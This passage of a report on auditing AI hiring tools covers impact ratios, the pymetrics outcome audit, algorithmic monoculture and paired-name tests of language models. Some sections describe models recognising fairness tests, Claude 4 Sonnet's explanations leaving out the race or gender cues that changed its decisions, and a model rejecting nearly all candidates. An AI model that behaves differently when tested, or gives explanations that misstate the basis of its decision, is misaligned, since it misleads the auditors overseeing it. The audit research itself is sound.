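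The rule is weakest when developers use it as a target. Raghavan and Kim warn that using such tests to shape a model raises further concerns, including gaming. Suppose a vendor's tool carefully picks the best 50 of 100 people in group A and picks 50 of 100 in group B at random. The impact ratio is 1. But if 30% of group B is qualified, only about 15 of the 50 people picked from it can do the job, while better applicants from the same group are rejected. Poor performance by those hired may then seem to confirm a prejudice against group B. The impact ratio doesn't measure how well the tool selects within a group, so an investigator also needs evidence that the scores are valid within each group.

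The Office of Legal Counsel objects to the whole framework. Its June 2026 opinion calls the Guidelines unconstitutional because they allow liability for unequal effects alone, whatever the employer's likely intent, and so push employers to take race into account. The Office would presume that selection procedures such as aptitude tests are job-related, and it rejects the Guidelines' demands for validation studies as too onerous. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026), Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, defends the existing approach, arguing that civil rights law rightly tests any screening device by whether it measures what the job requires.

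The opinion's concern is partly justified for an employer that adjusts its results until the ratio reaches 0.8, but much less so for one that notices a gap, checks whether its test predicts performance and drops the test if it doesn't. Under the opinion, statistics can be one kind of evidence of intentional discrimination, so employers would still have reason to keep them.

The EEOC may soon rescind the Guidelines. According to Constangy's *The Big Ten* (2026), it submitted the final rule for White House review in July, along with a proposal to end the related record-keeping. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that the Justice Department's opinion doesn't amend Title VII or end private and state-law claims. But if employers stop keeping the records, investigators will struggle to calculate even a simple impact ratio.

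### Which measure to use

An investigator can start from what she wants to know and check whether she has the necessary information.

| Question | Measure | Information needed |
|---|---|---|
| Does the tool advance one group less often? | Impact ratio | Who applied and who advanced |
| Could chance explain the gap? | *z*-test, or an exact test for very small samples | The same, as numbers of people |
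| Do qualified people have the same chance in every group? | True-positive rate | Who was qualified, including among those rejected |
| Do unqualified people get through more easily in one group? | False-positive rate | The same |
| Is a recommendation equally reliable for every group? | Precision | Who was qualified among those advanced |
| Do the scores relate to the job? | Validity study | Job performance, or a close analysis of the work |
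| Could the employer choose as well with a smaller gap? | Comparison with alternative tools | The validity and impact ratio of each |
| Does changing only a name change the decision? | Paired test, with McNemar's test for significance | A way to submit matched applications |

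## Auditing the results of a tool in use

An *outcome audit* applies measures such as the impact ratio to a tool's past decisions on real applicants. It can reveal a disadvantage that an inspection of the design missed, including one that appeared only after launch. The steps are roughly these:

1. *Obtain the records.* For each application, the auditor needs the opening, the date, the tool's score and decision, and the applicant's group. A code number in place of the name lets her follow one person across several openings.
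2. *Fix the unit of analysis.* She decides whether to compare groups within each opening, within each employer or across everything the vendor screens.
3. *Handle missing data.* She finds out how many applicants have no recorded group, and why.
4. *Compute the measures* for every unit with enough applicants.
5. *Correct for the number of tests*, because some gaps will be due to chance.
6. *Look for causes.*

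Bommasani and colleagues carried out most of these steps on pymetrics' records from December 2018 to December 2022, which cover 4,197,168 applications to 1,746 openings at 156 employers. Their contract let pymetrics review a draft for 30 days and remove confidential information, but not block publication. Before counting, they deleted duplicate applications and models that had never scored a real applicant.

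Few outsiders get such access to a vendor's data. The researchers worry that their findings will discourage other vendors from sharing data, and they suggest that legislators consider requiring vendors to share it, as the European Union does for very large online platforms.

### How pooling hides a gap

Suppose a tool screens two groups for two openings, and 100 people from each group apply to each.

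| | Group one advanced | Group two advanced | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First opening | 80 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.63, against group two |
| Second opening | 30 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.50, against group one |
| Both together | 110 of 200 | 110 of 200 | 1.00 |

If a tool favours group one for the first job and group two for the second, and the two biases cancel out, an auditor who pooled the openings would report perfect equality. But someone from group two who wanted the first job gains nothing when the tool favours other members of her group for the second.

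Pooling results across openings can also create a gap between groups that doesn't exist within any single opening. Suppose a tool advances 80% of each group's applicants for one opening and 20% for another. If group one sends 90 of its 100 applications to the easier opening and group two sends 90 of its 100 to the harder one, the pooled rates are 74% and 26%.

In the pymetrics records, pooling hid gaps. The table gives the results for the four largest racial groups:

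| Group | Pooled selection rate | Pooled impact ratio | Openings tested | Openings with adverse impact | Share of the group's applications sent there |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 883 | 47 (5.3%) | 14.7% |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 772 | 82 (10.6%) | 25.9% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 748 | 6 (0.8%) | 1.6% |
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 877 | 4 (0.5%) | 0.8% |

Every pooled ratio is well above 0.8, which agrees with earlier results published by pymetrics' own researchers. Yet about a quarter of Black people's applications went to openings where the tool had an adverse impact on Black applicants. If the tool had recommended each group in those openings at the rate of the most selected group, another 11,513 applications from Black people and 29,320 from Asian people would have passed.

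The researchers' news article, Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), says that 26% of Black applicants applied to such openings, but in the paper that figure is a share of applications. The share of people who applied to at least one such opening was 30.7% for Black applicants and 18.5% for Asian applicants. The article also says that these tools increase racial bias. The study can't show that, because it has no record of how recruiters would have judged the same people.

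To explain the pooled result, Stanford HAI imagines a tool that favours Black applicants for warehouse jobs and rejects them for finance jobs, so that the two patterns cancel out. Some cancelling may have occurred, but only four openings had an adverse impact on White applicants, so dilution by openings with little disparity was probably more important. Suppose a tool advances 50% of White and 30% of Black applicants for one opening, and 50% and 48% for nine others of the same size. The ratio of the Black rate to the White rate is 0.60 for the first opening and 0.92 for all ten pooled.

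The 82 openings are only a tenth of those tested, but they drew an average of about 490 applications each from Black people. That average is high partly because of the significance test, which may have missed equally wide gaps at openings with fewer applicants.

The opening is the natural unit for an audit because US guidelines assess adverse impact job by job, and because people apply for a particular opening, not to a vendor such as pymetrics. An auditor may still have to combine very small openings, and it is safest to combine those at the same employer that use the same model. Grouping by occupation is riskier because an average can hide adverse impact in individual openings. Black applicants' average impact ratio for computing and mathematical jobs was 0.81, just above the 0.8 threshold, although they faced adverse impact in 8 of the 48 openings tested.

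Results for combinations of race and sex are harder to interpret. The researchers found an adverse impact on women as a whole at 1.8% of openings and on Black women at 8.5%. The openings with an adverse impact on Black women received 44% of Black women's applications. This analysis compared each combination with the most successful of eight groups. The best of eight rates tends to be higher than the best of four, which makes a ratio below 0.8 more likely.

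### Applicants with no recorded race

About 60% of the applicants had no recorded race. Employers decided whether pymetrics could ask for it, and Wilson and colleagues reported that over 75% of players completed its optional survey. So race is probably missing mostly because employers didn't let pymetrics ask, not because applicants declined to answer.

The two kinds of gap cause different problems. If an employer collected nothing, the auditor can't test its openings at all. Bommasani and colleagues tested only openings where at least 30 applicants had given their race, and 974 of the 1,746 dropped out of the comparison for Black applicants, so the 10.6% is a share of the remaining 772. They expect that they undercounted adverse impact, and they are surely right about the total number of affected openings and people. But the share of affected openings could be higher or lower among employers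 that collected no data.

Applicants who decline to answer demographic questions can distort the selection rates within an opening. Suppose 100 White and 100 Black people apply, and the tool advances 50 of the White applicants and 35 of the Black applicants, so the ratio of their selection rates is 0.70. Every White applicant gives their race, and so do all 35 Black applicants who advance, but only 35 of the 65 rejected Black applicants do. The records then show that 35 of 70 Black applicants advanced, or 50%, the same rate as for White applicants. Such a strong link between being rejected and not answering is unlikely here, since pymetrics asked its questions right after the games, presumably before people knew the result. But people who play differently may also differ in how willing they are to answer.

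An auditor can check for this by comparing the selection rates of people who answered and people who didn't. Similar rates are some reassurance, but not proof. She could also guess each person's race from their name and address, but wrong guesses mix the groups together and usually make a real gap look smaller. Bommasani and colleagues had no names and didn't guess anyone's race.

### Correcting for hundreds of tests

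To apply the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, the auditor calculates a *p*-value for each opening, which is the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least as wide. She lists the *p*-values from smallest to largest. With *m* openings, she compares the first with 0.05/*m*, the second with 2 × 0.05/*m*, and so on. She then finds the last *p*-value in the list that is no larger than its limit. The opening it belongs to and all the openings before it count as significant.

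Suppose five openings have *p*-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.025, 0.041 and 0.30. The limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the first three openings count. Without the correction, the fourth would count too, because 0.041 is below 0.05.

In the pymetrics data, the correction reduced the number of openings with an adverse impact on Black applicants from 136 to 82, and on Asian applicants from 75 to 47. For Hispanic applicants, the number fell from 46 to 6, so most of those gaps could easily have arisen by chance. The correction is designed to limit false alarms to about 5% of the results that remain, or perhaps four of the 82. Bommasani and colleagues note that the uncorrected results may matter just as much for enforcement, since an agency may choose to investigate a single employer.

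### Why a model can pass before launch and fail in use

Pymetrics had required its models to meet the four-fifths rule before release, and the Northeastern inspectors had confirmed that its standard code enforced this. The later results are consistent with the inspection because the company tested each model on a balanced pool of past players, while the outcome audit used actual applicants.

Suppose a model advances 70% of bold players and 40% of cautious ones. In the test pool, half of group A and 45% of group B are bold, so the model advances 55% of A and 53.5% of B, a ratio of 0.97. Then a trading firm advertises a job, and 90% of the applicants from group A are bold, compared with 40% of those from group B. The same model now advances 67% of A and 52% of B, and the ratio falls to 0.78.

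Luck in the original test could also contribute, since pymetrics tried many combinations of inputs for each model, and a measured ratio of 0.81 leaves little room for error. Some clients had also asked for changes to the fairness test. Raghavan and Kim recommend that developers combine several measures, because developers have information while building a model that later auditors lack.

The records don't show which of these explanations is right. In Smith's *Q&A* (2026), an interview published by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, Sarah Bana, a coauthor of the study, says the study contains no causal evidence. She guesses that how people play the games acts as a proxy for race. One game uses balloons to measure tolerance for risk, and someone close to the poverty line may have good reason to be careful. She also suspects that the employees whom pymetrics used as models weren't very diverse.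 The company might know more, but its owner, Harver, did not respond to a request for comment (Fortune, 2026).

An auditor with access to the models could narrow down why a model that passed its original test failed in use. She could first rerun the model on the original test pool. If it still passes, the difference lies in who applied. She could then give every applicant the same result on one game at a time and see when the gap between groups shrinks. If the balloon game accounts for most of the gap, the employer has to show that appetite for risk matters in the job or stop using that game.

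### Rejection by every employer that uses one vendor

An applicant rejected by one employer may also be rejected by the next if both use the same vendor's hiring tool. Researchers call this shared reliance on one vendor an *algorithmic monoculture*, and they call rejection from every opening a person applied to *systemic rejection*. Systemic rejection can happen to people of any race, so comparing groups may not reveal it.

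Bommasani and colleagues found 42 models that more than one employer used. But few people applied to two employers that used the same model, so most repeated rejections came from different models that processed the same stored game results in similar ways.

Some people will be rejected from every opening they apply to through bad luck, so the researchers calculated a baseline for how often this would happen if each opening kept its own rejection rate but decisions were independent across openings. On average, pymetrics' models rejected 41.8% of applications. At that rate, four independent decisions would all be rejections for about 3% of people (0.418⁴). Among the 35,712 people who applied to exactly four openings, 10%, or roughly 3,600, were rejected from all four. The 3% figure is only a rough comparison because the researchers' baseline uses each opening's own rate, but the observed share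 was higher than that baseline for every number of applications.

Only 522 people applied to exactly ten openings, and 4% of them, about 21 people, failed at all ten. Press coverage can make this outcome sound common. The result for people who applied to four openings is much more reliable than the result for ten.

A rate above the baseline doesn't prove that anything went wrong. Suppose half of all applicants can do a job, and two employers identify them perfectly without sharing any software. Because both employers are right, they reject the same half, so 50% of applicants are rejected twice, while the baseline is 25%. The researchers had no measure of how good the applicants were, and acknowledge that they can't say whether the people rejected everywhere would have done well.

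For comparison, they reanalysed a field experiment by Patrick Kline and colleagues, who sent about 83,000 made-up applications to 108 large US companies. The baseline worked well there. It predicted that 33.3% of applicants with four applications would get no reply from any employer, and 28.9% got none. For those with ten, it predicted 6.4%, and the actual figure was 3.2%. The researchers conclude that the excess in the pymetrics data may be distinctive of a single vendor.

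This comparison is weaker than it looks because the résumés differed little in quality, so employers had little to agree about. Kline's team designed them to be equally appealing, and Bommasani and colleagues counted two résumés as one applicant if they shared a first and last name and nine other details, such as race and membership of certain clubs. Real applicants differ a great deal in quality, so even recruiters deciding independently would often reject the same ones. A fairer test would follow real people across employers that use different vendors, but the researchers know of no practical way to get such data.

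The researchers also asked pymetrics to run a random sample of applicants through its other models, which yielded results for 939 people and 495 models. The least successful person passed 52 models. But people don't apply for every kind of job. When the researchers assumed that applicants would try openings linked to their own through other people's applications, it took 25 applications to bring the risk of failing everywhere below one in a thousand, compared with 10 if the models' decisions had been independent.

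### Whether a shared algorithm is objectionable

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), the philosopher Brian Hedden and the computer scientist Manish Raghavan think that critics have exaggerated the danger of employers sharing an algorithm. They start from the fact that a shared algorithm doesn't change the number of jobs. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten will be left without one, whether or not the employers share software.

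An applicant rejected by one employer may also still be hired by another. Suppose two firms use the same ranking of three applicants, and each hires one. The first firm hires the top-ranked applicant, and the second hires the runner-up, whom the first had turned down. If the ranking is random, each applicant has a one-in-three chance of ending up jobless, the same as if the firms used separate random rankings.

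One could reply that pymetrics affected whose applications a recruiter would probably read rather than ranking people for jobs, and that a varied set of screens would give more people the chance to be read. Hedden and Raghavan answer that getting past a screen is worth little to someone who doesn't get the job, though they concede that an interview can provide practice and confidence. Their answer seems right about the total benefit, but it doesn't settle who gets the jobs or whether the same people are rejected every time.

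They argue that any decent algorithm will respond to new qualifications and recent work, so a person's place in the ranking can change. They dismiss as a caricature the idea of a system that scores people once and passes the result from firm to firm, giving people no chance to improve. But that description is fairly accurate for pymetrics, which reused people's game results for 330 days. A new diploma would not have changed those results.

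Whether a shared algorithm is worse for a racial group than a mixture depends on the algorithms. If every available algorithm ranks one group or another last, a single shared one is certain to exclude a group, while a mixture may not. If none is that extreme, the mixture can sometimes do worse. Hedden and Raghavan add that discrimination may be easier to find and correct when one algorithm produces all the results. The pymetrics study partly supports this, since one vendor's records covered 156 employers, but finding the problem required unusual cooperation from the vendor.

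They take more seriously the objection that a shared algorithm wastes information. In their simulations, firms could estimate the true ability of 1,000 candidates only with some error. Firms that made separate estimates hired better people overall than firms that shared a single estimate of the same quality. With a shared algorithm, a good candidate may also keep losing out because of early bad luck, while separate algorithms give that person several chances to prove the estimate wrong.

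Their remedy is a shared algorithm that averages all the separate estimates, which was the best at choosing good people in the simulations. They admit that building one may be impractical, because somebody would still have to produce every estimate. A tool based on twelve games and one client's employees falls far short of that. They also argue that firms will look for their own information if they benefit from it, and that the best possible outcome is therefore at most twice as good as the one self-interested firms reach. A loss of up to half would still be worrying, but they expect it usually to be much smaller. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), a mathematical study of a similar hiring market, also finds no grave risk to overall welfare. But overall welfare is a total, so it can be high even if a few people receive most of the rejections.

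Much of the disagreement depends on whether the shared score measures ability. If it does, employers judging separately would also have turned down most of the people who fail everywhere. If it doesn't, a monoculture repeatedly excludes the same people for no good reason. An employer can test this by following Bana's advice, in Smith's interview, to let a random subset of applicants through the first stage and see how they do. Suppose the warehouse hires 50 people at random from those its tool rejected and 50 from those it recommended. If 35 of the recommended workers do well and only 15 of the rejected ones do, the tool is useful. If the numbers are 35 and 33, the tool is rejecting people who do almost as well as those it recommends.

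## Testing a tool with paired applications

In a paired test, an investigator submits two applications that are identical except for one detail, such as the name. If the tool advances only one of them, the reason must be the name or chance. An outcome audit compares real applicants, who differ in much besides race or sex, so a gap in the results isn't enough to identify the cause.

This makes a paired test good at finding disparate treatment, but it can miss disparate impact completely. Suppose the investigator tests the warehouse's filter, which rejects résumés with six-month gaps in employment. She submits a résumé with a gap twice, once as Emily and once as Greg. The filter rejects both, so the test finds no difference in how it treats men and women, even if the filter excludes far more women because more of them have gaps.

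### What paired tests found about employers

Researchers first used such tests on people. For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) answered more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements in Boston and Chicago with 4,870 invented résumés. They usually sent each employer four résumés, a higher-quality pair and a lower-quality pair. They randomly gave one résumé in each pair a distinctively White name and the other a distinctively Black name.

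Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with White names and 6.45% of those with Black names. An applicant with a White name had to send about 10 résumés to get one callback, and an applicant with a Black name about 15. Employers favoured the White names in 111 cases and the Black names in 46. The other employers treated both alike, usually by calling no one back. A better résumé raised the callback rate by 2.3 percentage points for White names but by only 0.5 points for Black names, an increase that could be due to chance.

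A recruiter would notice two copies of the same résumé, so the researchers had to send different ones. They relied on random assignment to make the two groups equally good on average.

In *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) repeated the test on a much larger scale, with about 83,000 applications. This is the experiment that Bommasani and colleagues compared with the pymetrics records. Employers contacted 25.1% of applicants with White names and 23.0% of those with Black names. After adjusting for other details on the résumés, the researchers estimated the gap at 2.1 percentage points, about 9% of the contact rate for Black names.

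Companies differed widely around this average. The most discriminatory fifth accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Men and women had almost the same contact rate overall, but only because some companies favoured men and others favoured women.

These results reflect both the companies and any software they used, so they don't measure human judgment alone. However, the gaps varied little between the outside vendors that ran the companies' application sites, and Kline and colleagues concluded that screening algorithms probably didn't explain why some companies discriminated more than others. They also note that statistics from such a test may or may not be enough to win a disparate-treatment lawsuit on their own.

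### Running the test on software

Software doesn't get suspicious in the way a recruiter does, so an investigator can usually submit exact copies. The procedure goes roughly like this:

1. *Choose the base résumés.* They should suit the actual job, and many should be borderline, because a name can't change the decision on someone whom the tool would always accept or always reject. When Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, told language models to accept only the top 10% of candidates, Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everyone, and they had to use an older model for that test.
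2. *Choose the cue.* This is the detail that will differ, such as a name, a pronoun or a college. The investigator needs many names for each group, so that the result doesn't depend on one unusual name.
3. *Fix the plan.* Before seeing any results, she decides how many pairs to submit, which comparison matters most and how large a gap would be worth acting on.
4. *Submit both versions.* She uses the employer's own instruction and decision interface. If the tool compares several applicants at once, she varies their list order. On a live application site, each version also needs its own email address and phone number.
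5. *Submit some exact duplicates.* Language models can answer the same question differently on different occasions, and duplicates show how often this happens.
6. *Compare the two decisions in each pair.*

The fifth step can prevent a serious misreading. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) includes a small experiment in which a language model suggested jobs for male and female versions of eight résumés. The overlap between the top five suggestions for men and for women averaged 0.53, where 1 means identical lists. But the overlap was about as low, 0.52, when the researchers submitted exactly the same résumé twice, so the 0.53 is not by itself evidence of gender bias.

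### McNemar's test

Most pairs in a paired test get the same decision twice, and these say nothing about which group the tool favours. The useful ones are the *discordant* pairs, in which the tool advances one version and rejects the other. If the name makes no difference, each group should win about half of them. McNemar's test measures how far the split is from even. Let *b* be the number of pairs in which only the first group's version advances, and *c* the number in which only the second group's does. The statistic, with a small correction for working in whole numbers, is

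χ² = (|*b* − *c*| − 1)² / (*b* + *c*).

If the name made no difference, chance would produce a value above 3.84 about 5% of the time.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, used this test on 14 language models. They took 6,006 real US advertisements for entry-level jobs and created four pairs of applicants for each, 24,024 pairs in all. The two applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a distinctively White name and the other a distinctively Black name. The researchers gave each model one profile at a time and asked for a yes or no on whether to invite the applicant to a phone interview.

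The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, gave both applicants the same answer in 22,628 pairs. It advanced only the White name in 953 pairs and only the Black name in 443. The difference is 510 pairs, or 2.12% of the total, so White names had an advantage of 2.12 percentage points. The test gives

χ² = (510 − 1)² / 1,396 = 259,081 / 1,396 ≈ 186,

which is far too large to be chance. The *z*-test for two separate groups would give a *z* of about 8 for the same data. The square root of 186, which is on the same scale, is 13.6. McNemar's test is more sensitive here because both applicants in a pair have the same qualifications, so differences between résumés cancel out.

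An exact calculation is safer when there are few discordant pairs. Suppose the warehouse tests 200 pairs and finds 12 discordant ones, with the White-named application doing better in 9. If either application were equally likely to do better, a split at least this lopsided in either direction would occur about 15% of the time, so this result isn't convincing evidence of bias.

The investigator can estimate beforehand how many pairs she needs. If *d* is the share of pairs that will be discordant and *g* is the gap she wants to detect, the gap's standard error with *n* pairs is roughly √(*d*/*n*). To have an 80% chance of a significant result, the gap must be about 2.8 standard errors, which means

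*n* ≈ 7.8*d* / *g*².

Detecting a gap of 2.12 points in a tool like GPT-3.5-turbo, where 5.8% of pairs are discordant, would take about 1,000 pairs. A gap half as large would take about 4,000.

These calculations treat every pair as independent, but the peculiarities of a job advertisement may affect all four pairs sent to it. Gao and colleagues therefore also ran an analysis that treated each advertisement as a unit, and reached the same conclusions.

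### The same test on newer models

The direction of the gap changed in later models. The table gives five examples, with positive gaps favouring White names.

| Model and release | Only White name advanced | Only Black name advanced | Gap in points | McNemar's χ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo, 2023 | 953 | 443 | +2.12 | 186 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 2024 | 1,460 | 2,183 | −3.01 | 143 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, 2025 | 985 | 1,234 | −1.04 | 28 |
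| GPT-5.4-mini, 2026 | 871 | 904 | −0.14 | 0.6 |
| GLM-5.1, 2026 | 511 | 895 | −1.60 | 104 |

None of the 13 models released since 2024 significantly favoured White names. Among the eight released since 2025, the advantage for Black names ranged from 0.14 to 1.60 points, and it remained significant in four after a correction for testing many models. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men, by 1.92 points, while the newer models tested for gender favoured women or showed no clear gap.

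Gao and colleagues suggest that developers, in later training meant to make the models behave well, first overcorrected the old bias and then moved towards neutrality. That is plausible, but they didn't test it, and their evidence for the old bias comes from a single model. They also say GPT-3.5-turbo's gap was larger than the one in the experiment by Kline's team, which they put at 1.6 points. The team's published article gives 2.1 points, so the two gaps were about equal.

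The same percentage-point gap can mean different things when overall selection rates differ. Employers contacted about a quarter of applicants, whereas GPT-3.5-turbo advanced 91%. With a two-point gap, the model rejected about 8% of applicants with White names and 10% of those with Black names.

Names can affect individual decisions even when the gap between groups is near zero. GPT-5.4-mini changed its decision in 1,775 pairs, about 7% of the total, but the changes went almost equally in both directions. Without exact duplicates for comparison, nobody can tell how many of those changes were due to the names rather than random variation. An applicant who lost an interview because of a name might have a reasonable complaint even if both groups were affected about equally.

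Other researchers have found larger gaps, or gaps in the opposite direction. They usually changed several things at once, including the models, the judgment they asked for, the cues and the surrounding instructions, so comparing two studies can't show which change mattered. Some researchers, however, varied one of these things while holding the others fixed.

### When the tool estimates a salary

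A model can favour a group in one judgment and disadvantage it in another. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) report work from a 2024 thesis that asked several early models three questions about the same résumés. The models were more likely to hire a woman than an otherwise identical man and generally rated her as better qualified, but most of them recommended paying her less. Those models are now mainly of historical interest, but the result shows why an investigator who checks only interview decisions shouldn't assume that a salary tool is fair.

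Keita and colleagues also tested salary estimates. They took 2,484 résumés without names and made 12 versions of each, one for every combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. They then had five models estimate a salary for every version in two roles, a regular recruiter and a senior human resources expert trained in fairness. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was higher for the male versions, by 0.98% to 2.82%. Assigning the expert role didn't reliably narrow the gap.

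The male and female versions differed in more than name, title and pronouns. A woman might appear as an "understanding" professional and "people manager", and a man as a "technical" professional and "technical lead". An employer might pay a technical lead more regardless of gender, so the main result doesn't isolate the effect of being a woman.

The researchers therefore ran a second experiment on 300 résumés with four of the models. They combined male and female names, titles and pronouns with both sets of descriptions, which gave four versions:

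- a man with the male description
- a man with the female description
- a woman with the male description
- a woman with the female description

Comparing a man and a woman with the same description isolates the effect of the name, title and pronouns, while comparing the two descriptions for the same person isolates the effect of the wording. With DeepSeek as a regular recruiter, the male name, title and pronouns added 1.47% to the salary and the male description added 1.03%, for a total of 2.50%.

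The male description raised the estimate in all eight combinations of model and role. The male name, title and pronouns clearly raised it for three of the four models in the regular recruiter role, but for only one in the senior expert role. Where their effect was clear, they accounted for between a third and three-fifths of the gap. An employer that hid names would therefore have removed only part of it.

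The models in this study include old ones, such as GPT-4o-mini from 2024 and GPT-3.5, which OpenAI has since retired. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to what a current model would do, but the four-version design can be used to test any model.

### What a name conveys

A name suggests a person's race, but it may also suggest social class, age or where someone grew up. If a tool rejects an applicant named Lakisha, an investigator has to consider whether it reacted to race or to something else.

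Bertrand and Mullainathan chose names that were much more common in one racial group than the other in Massachusetts birth records. They then asked people in Chicago what race they associated with each name, and dropped names such as Maurice and Jerome, which many people didn't recognise as distinctively Black. To check whether class explained the results, they compared each name's callback rate with the education of mothers who had given their babies that name, and found little relationship. Kline and colleagues found no clear difference in callback rates between first names within the same race and sex. Both results make it more likely that employers were responding to race, though they don't rule out every other association with the names.

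A test with names like Lakisha and Jamal can't measure how an employer treats the average Black applicant, because many Black people don't have distinctively Black names. A recruiter may also not notice an applicant's name.

An investigator can ask a language model what it infers from a cue. Keita and colleagues did this with versions of an application that signaled race or ethnicity through affiliations and languages as well as names. Four models identified the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions as intended at least 98.5% of the time. They identified the Native American versions only 48% of the time and the White versions 8%, mostly because they answered that they couldn't tell. Comparing the Black and White versions in that study was therefore closer to comparing a Black applicant with one of unstated race.

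Removing the name from a résumé doesn't remove every cue to the applicant's race. Karvonen and Marks added membership of a college's alumni network to anonymous résumés. Some résumés listed Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, and others listed Georgetown or Emory, which are mostly White. The models favoured the applicants from the historically Black colleges.

The models might have been reacting to some other feature of the colleges, so the researchers tried changing how the models represented race internally. They compared each model's internal activity on texts about Black and White people to find a direction that separated the two. Then, while the model read the résumés, they moved its activity along that direction to the midpoint, and did the same for gender. This removed most of the gap between colleges, even though the direction came from texts other than the résumés,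 which is fairly strong evidence that the models had treated the college as a proxy for race. The technique requires access to a model's internal workings, which an employer that rents a model from a vendor usually doesn't have.

### Adding a realistic context

A short test prompt may leave out much of what a model reads when an employer uses it. Karvonen and Marks began with simple prompts that told the models not to discriminate, and found almost no bias. They then added a real company's name, location and culture description, but kept the instructions against discrimination. With text from Meta's careers page, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured Black applicants by 6 to 9 percentage points. Across all models and contexts, the gaps reached 12 points, always in favour of Black or female applicants.

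The praise for diversity on Meta's page doesn't seem to explain the gaps, because gaps of similar size remained when the researchers deleted those phrases. The gap disappeared when they asked the models to reason step by step before answering, but it came back when they added an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. An employer therefore can't assume that a test result still holds after adding a sentence to make the model more selective.

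The model's explanations also don't reliably reveal bias. The researchers found 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when they changed only the applicant's apparent race or gender, and none of its explanations mentioned race or gender. A recruiter reading them would have found ordinary reasons about skills and experience. The difference was visible only when the two versions of each résumé were compared.

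These gaps are several times larger than those Gao's team found in models from 2025 and 2026. Gao's prompt named the company but didn't describe its culture, which may account for some of the difference. This is a guess, because the two teams also used different résumés and mostly different models. Karvonen and Marks usually left out a detailed job description, so their tests weren't fully realistic either.

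### Rankings, and models that recognise the test

Who benefits may also depend on the form of the question. In Martin Lukk's 2026 study of charitable aid, models favoured minority applicants when they rated requests one at a time, but penalised some of them when they ranked requests side by side. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested whether the same reversal occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, and asked for a rating from 1 to 5, a yes or no, or a ranking of four applicants.

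The reversal didn't appear. None of the 36 planned comparisons, which covered three fields, three forms of question and four groups, was significant after correction for the number of tests. In hiring, Black names were rated 0.047 points higher on the five-point scale, about half the advantage Lukk found. The researchers allowed tied ranks in their prompts, whereas Lukk required a strict order, and they acknowledge that forcing an order may have caused part of the original reversal.

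An applicant's position in the list mattered about as much as any demographic detail. Applicants listed first gained an estimated 0.11 of a place in the ranking, nearly twice the largest demographic effect, but the difference between the two effects could easily have been chance. Roy and colleagues found an advantage for the résumé listed last, so no general rule can correct for list order. Investigators have to put each group in each position equally often.

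Vohra and Ravikiran also examined whether models could detect that they were being tested. In the most obvious version of the test, a model saw the same résumé under four names, each associated with a different race, and always ranked all four equally. In a separate session, the researchers showed the models their requests and asked them to describe in their own words what each was for. The models described these requests as tests of fairness or bias 89% of the time.

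The models also gave equal ranks to four résumés that differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, and they described those requests as fairness tests just as often as the requests that tested for race. The fact that they recognised the test therefore does not show that they hid a racial preference. Equal ranks are the correct answer for identical applications, so the obvious test does not show how a model would choose between people whose qualifications differ.

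For this reason, the researchers also used disguised sets of four résumés that differed in quality. Over many sets, names from each race appeared equally often on the best and worst résumés and in each position. A racial preference would show up in the averages, but no single request looked like a test. When the models described the requests in their own words, they called only 2% of them fairness tests. When the researchers offered a list of possible purposes that included testing for bias, the figure rose to 70%. It was 74% for similar sets with no racial contrast, so the list must have prompted the answer.

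One of their checks also produced a false alarm. One rewording of the instructions seemed to lower the ratings of Black applicants by 0.32 points. They then found that the schedule for that check had assigned weaker résumés to Black names, with an average rating of 2.96 under the original instruction, against 3.39 for White names. When they compared the same résumés under both sets of names, the effect of the rewording almost disappeared. An investigator who tests only a sample of her pairs should check that each group still has the same applications.

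### What a null result permits one to say

Since a small test can miss a real gap, investigators need to know how large a gap theirs could detect. To find out, they can plant a disparity by adding a known gap to the data, then check whether the analysis recovers it. Vohra and Ravikiran did this with their triage rankings. A planted gap of 0.50 was estimated at 0.48, and one of 0.25 at 0.19. At 0.10 and 0.05, the estimates were too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The method could therefore find large gaps but could not reliably find the small ones that researchers were arguing about.

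An *equivalence test* checks whether any gap is too small to matter, which is more useful than checking whether a gap is significant. The investigator first chooses a margin, the smallest gap that would matter to her. She then calculates a 90% interval, a range of gaps reasonably compatible with the data. If the whole interval lies within the margin, she can say that any gap is probably smaller than the margin.

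Suppose the warehouse sets a margin of one percentage point and tests 200 pairs. Twelve are discordant, six in favor of the White name and six in favor of the Black name. The measured gap is zero, but the interval extends about 2.8 points in each direction, so the tool could still have a gap well above the margin. With 4,000 pairs and 240 discordant ones, split evenly, the measured gap is again zero, but the interval extends only about 0.6 points each way, which rules out a gap of one point.

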